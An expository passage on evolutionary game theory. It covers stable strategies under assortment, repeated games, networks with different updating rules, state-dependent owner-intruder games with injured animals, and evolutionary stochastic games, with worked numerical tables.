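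Alger and Weibull also find that purely selfish preferences are unstable in many interactions whenever r is positive, but their prisoner's dilemma is an exception when r is small. In that game, full defection is stable up to r = 1/4 and full cooperation from r = 2/3. These thresholds are the same as for Axelrod's payoffs, because the game only adds 2 to each payoff. Between the thresholds players randomise, and siblings cooperate two thirds of the time. In the donation game both thresholds are 1/3, so there is no middle range.

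*Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample to the theorem about preferences. Players choose an effort level, and the benefit depends mostly on the higher of the two efforts. With r = 1/2, the residents choose 1.5 and earn 3.75. A mutant that is indifferent between 1.45 and 1.55, and picks each half the time, earns about 3.751. The residents' choice is the only best reply among single effort levels, but the theorem's proof overlooks mutants that randomise between two levels. Akdeniz and colleagues repair the theorem by restricting which mutants can appear, and call the failure relatively minor.

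They consider another limitation more important. If randomised equilibria are allowed, ordinary altruists, who add r times the partner's payoff to their own, can be stable in games where Alger and Weibull's moral type is not. The two types behave identically in many games, so their behaviour would not reveal which preferences had evolved.

### Repetition with a little assortment

Assortment does not remove the ties in a repeated game without mistakes. Tit for tat and always cooperate still earn 20 in every combination, so both sides of condition 2 equal 40 and the condition fails. The same happens with any mutant that differs from a pure resident strategy only off the path of play, so no pure strategy is an ESS of the repeated game at any r.

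What changes is how far drift must go before another mutant can profit. If always cooperate has drifted to a share q in a population of tit for tat, a rare constant defector earns (1 − r)(3 + 27q), while everyone else earns 20:

| Assortment r | Share of always cooperate above which defectors invade |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 1/3 or more | defectors never invade |

A higher r also makes it easier for a population to leave defection. Once r is above 1/21, tit for tat invades always defect directly, even if suspicious tit for tat has not drifted in first.

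*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) studies this combination with machines of any finite size. With repetition alone, indirect invasions produced the cycles described earlier, and defection was substantially more common than cooperation. When a small amount of assortment was added, selection favoured high levels of cooperation, and the successful strategies were conditional. The calculations above suggest why so little assortment is enough. An assortment of 0.1 is far too low to support cooperation in a single round, but it is twice what tit for tat needs at δ = 0.9.

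### Neighbours on a network

A single number r cannot describe a population in which individuals compete with the same neighbours they play against. In Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Evolutionary Stability on Graphs*, each individual has k neighbours, at least three, and plays the game with all of them. Payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. Whether x is stable against y depends on k and on how individuals replace one another:

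| Updating rule | What happens at each step | Condition for x to be stable against y |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | an individual reproduces, more likely if it earns more, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | (k − 1) u(x, x) + u(x, y) > (k − 1) u(y, x) + u(y, y) |
| Death-birth | a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the site | (k² − 1) u(x, x) + u(x, y) > (k² − k − 1) u(y, x) + (k + 1) u(y, y) |
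| Imitation | a random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, favouring higher payoffs | (k² + 2k − 3) u(x, x) + 3u(x, y) > (k² + k − 3) u(y, x) + (k + 3) u(y, y) |

As k grows, all three conditions approach ordinary strictness, u(x, x) > u(y, x). Ohtsuki and Nowak explain the first condition by considering a resident and a mutant who face each other at the edge of a small cluster of mutants. Each has, on average, one mutant neighbour and k − 1 resident neighbours, and the one with the higher payoff is more likely to replace the other.

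Dividing the birth-death condition by k gives a familiar comparison. The residents must earn more than the mutants in a well-mixed population where mutants have a share of 1/k. The invasion barrier thus matters even for the rarest mutant, since a mutant that is rare in the whole population is still common in its own neighbourhood. Always defect has a barrier of 1/18 against tit for tat at δ = 0.9, so it is stable only if everyone has more than 18 neighbours. The other rules give similar limits:

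| Updating rule | With 3 neighbours, tit for tat resists always defect if | At δ = 0.9, always defect resists tit for tat if each player has |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | δ > 3/7 | at least 19 neighbours |
| Death-birth | δ > 0 | at least 22 neighbours |
| Imitation | δ > 1/5 | at least 22 neighbours |
| Well-mixed population | δ > 1/3 | no limit: it always resists |

These figures follow the general pattern that *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) found for reciprocators and defectors. Reciprocity is harder to stabilise under birth-death updating than in a well-mixed population, and easier under death-birth and imitation updating. Under all three rules, though, reciprocators can do better than defectors at any mix of the two, which never happens in a well-mixed population. In a single round of the donation game, cooperation is stable under death-birth updating if b/c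 is above k, and under imitation updating if b/c is above k + 2. Only defection is stable under birth-death updating.

A strategy can also spread by harming the neighbours it competes with. Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example in which A earns 2 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 3 against B. A is strict, but with three neighbours B invades under all three rules. A lone B player earns less per game than most A players, but its neighbours earn nothing from their games with it. In the opposite example, A earns 1 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 2 against A and 0 against B. A is not an equilibrium, yet it is stable with three neighbours because a B mutant raises the payoffs of the A players next to it.

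The formulas rely on an approximation for very large populations. Ohtsuki and Nowak found that they agreed well with simulations of 10,000 individuals on random networks with three to six neighbours each.

Strategies on a network can be compared by which one selection favours overall, as well as by their stability against rare mutants. For birth-death updating with weak selection, *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* finds that the network's structure does not affect which of two strategies is favoured. In a large population, the favoured strategy is the one with the larger barrier when everyone mixes at random. A network can therefore let tit for tat spread from a few individuals without changing which strategy has the advantage in the long run.

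### Healthy and injured animals

Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, point out that many organisms live in populations divided by class as well as by space, and that relatedness interacts with how individuals respond to their partners. Classes may differ in age, size or energy reserves, so a young animal and an old one can have different best actions against the same opponent.

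John McNamara and Alasdair Houston developed methods for finding the best action in each such state. In 1988 they applied them to a hawk-dove game in which animals with varying energy reserves contest food. A meal is worth a great deal to an animal that would otherwise starve overnight and little to one that is full, so no fixed payoff suits both. They valued an action by the offspring it brings now plus the offspring the animal can expect from the state it will be in afterwards, which is called that state's reproductive value. Records and the states in Leimar's theory also link present actions to later payoffs, but only because other players or the player's own strategy respond to them, whereas hunger affects an animal whatever anyone's strategy is.

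The owner-intruder game can be extended to animals that are either healthy or injured. All are born healthy. Each season, healthy animals meet in pairs over a resource worth two offspring, and each is equally likely to be the owner. If both fight, each wins half the time, and the loser starts the next season injured. A healthy animal, or one that has just lost a fight, survives to the next season with probability 0.9. The population stays the same size because only some offspring find a place to live.

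An injured animal has two options:

- It can rest. It has no offspring that season, but has an even chance of being healthy the next season. Otherwise it dies.
- It can compete without fighting, which brings one offspring on average. It then has an even chance of dying, and if it survives it is still injured.

Suppose the residents play Bourgeois when healthy and rest when injured. A healthy resident averages one offspring per season for an expected ten seasons, so its reproductive value is 10. An injured one has an even chance of becoming healthy, so its value is 5. Checking strictness means comparing the two actions in each situation, with residents' behaviour before and after:

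| Situation | Prescribed action | Expected offspring | Other action | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy owner | fight | 2 + 9 = 11 | give way | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Healthy intruder | give way | 0 + 9 = 9 | fight | 1 + 6.75 = 7.75 |
| Injured | rest | 0 + 5 = 5 | compete | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |

The prescribed action is strictly better every time. If only this season's offspring counted, the intruder would do better to fight and the injured animal to compete. The simple hawk-dove game takes the cost of injury as given, but here it is calculated from the difference between two reproductive values and equals 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5 offspring. These values depend on what the residents do, so one has to recalculate them before testing a different resident strategy.

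A strategy can pass this test and still have neutral mutants, as in the repeated game. Bourgeois is strict in both states, but Bourgeois players never fight each other, so none is ever injured. A mutant that competes when injured therefore has exactly as many offspring as a resident, both among residents and among other mutants.

Accidents remove the tie between residents and mutants. If 1 per cent of the healthy animals that survive a season start the next one injured, residents have 9.57 offspring over their lives and the mutants have 9.34. Chance often breaks such ties in nature, because weather and luck in finding food can bring an animal to almost any level of reserves whatever its strategy. But selection does not act on a strategy's instructions for a state that never occurs. In related work on how complex strategies arise, André concludes that gradual evolution cannot produce a strategy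 that distinguishes between two situations unless the distinction already brings an advantage in the existing population, and a plan for a state that no animal enters brings none.

Reproductive value also affects when selection favours helping a relative. In 1990, Peter Taylor showed how to add up a gene's small effects on different classes, weighting each effect by the reproductive value of the class. Suppose a healthy animal in the example can raise a sibling's chance of survival by lowering its own by 10 percentage points. With r = 1/2, selection favours helping a healthy sibling if the sibling gains more than 20 points, but an injured one only if it gains more than 40. If the helper is injured and gives up the same 10 points, selection favours helping a healthy sibling that gains more than 10, because the helper has less future reproduction to lose.

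### Games that move between states

*Evolutionary Stochastic Games*, by Flesch, Parthasarathy and colleagues, extends the ESS to games in which the state belongs to the environment. In each state the players face a different table of payoffs, and their actions set the probabilities of moving to each state. A strategy chooses an action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Fitness is the average payoff over a very long life, and the two ESS conditions apply to these averages.

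Flesch and colleagues assume that the game is irreducible, meaning that whichever strategies of this kind the players use, they keep returning to every state. Without this assumption there may be no symmetric equilibrium, and so no ESS. Their counterexample starts in a state with these payoffs:

| | Partner chooses first action | Partner chooses second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses first action | 3 | 5 |
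| Player chooses second action | 4 | 2, and the game moves for good to a state worth 2 per round |

If the partner always chooses the first action, the second is better because it earns 4 rather than 3. If the partner has any chance of choosing the second action, a player who also uses it will eventually end up in the bad state permanently. Always choosing the first action avoids this and earns at least 3 per round. So no strategy is a best reply to itself. Even a tiny probability of the second action leads to permanent losses, which a long-run average does not discount.

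Flesch and colleagues prove that every irreducible game with symmetric payoffs and transitions has a symmetric equilibrium. This equilibrium need not be an ESS, because rock-paper-scissors is an irreducible game with a single state and has no ESS. One of their examples has two states and a single ESS, in which players choose each of two actions half of the time in the first state and choose the first action with probability 5/7 in the second. Each player's average payoff is 3 per round. In the second state, the first action yields an immediate payoff 1/7 higher than the second action does, but it is 3/14 more likely to lead back to the first state. Being in the second state is worth 2/3 more than being in the first, so the expected future loss is 3/14 × 2/3 = 1/7, which cancels the immediate gain. Because the two actions do equally well, the ESS is not a strict equilibrium, as in the ordinary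 hawk-dove game.

A pure strategy can be strict in an irreducible game. Suppose that in each state the prescribed action is strictly better than any other, counting the value of the next state. A mutant with a different rule then loses something each time it visits a state where the rules differ. Its average loss per round is the sum, over those states, of how often it visits each one times what it loses there. Because the game is irreducible, the mutant visits every state with positive frequency, much as mistakes make every history possible. Its average loss is therefore positive, so the strategy is an ESS among strategies that respond only to the current state.

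If players could also remember earlier rounds and made no mistakes, strategies that differ only off the path of play would tie again.
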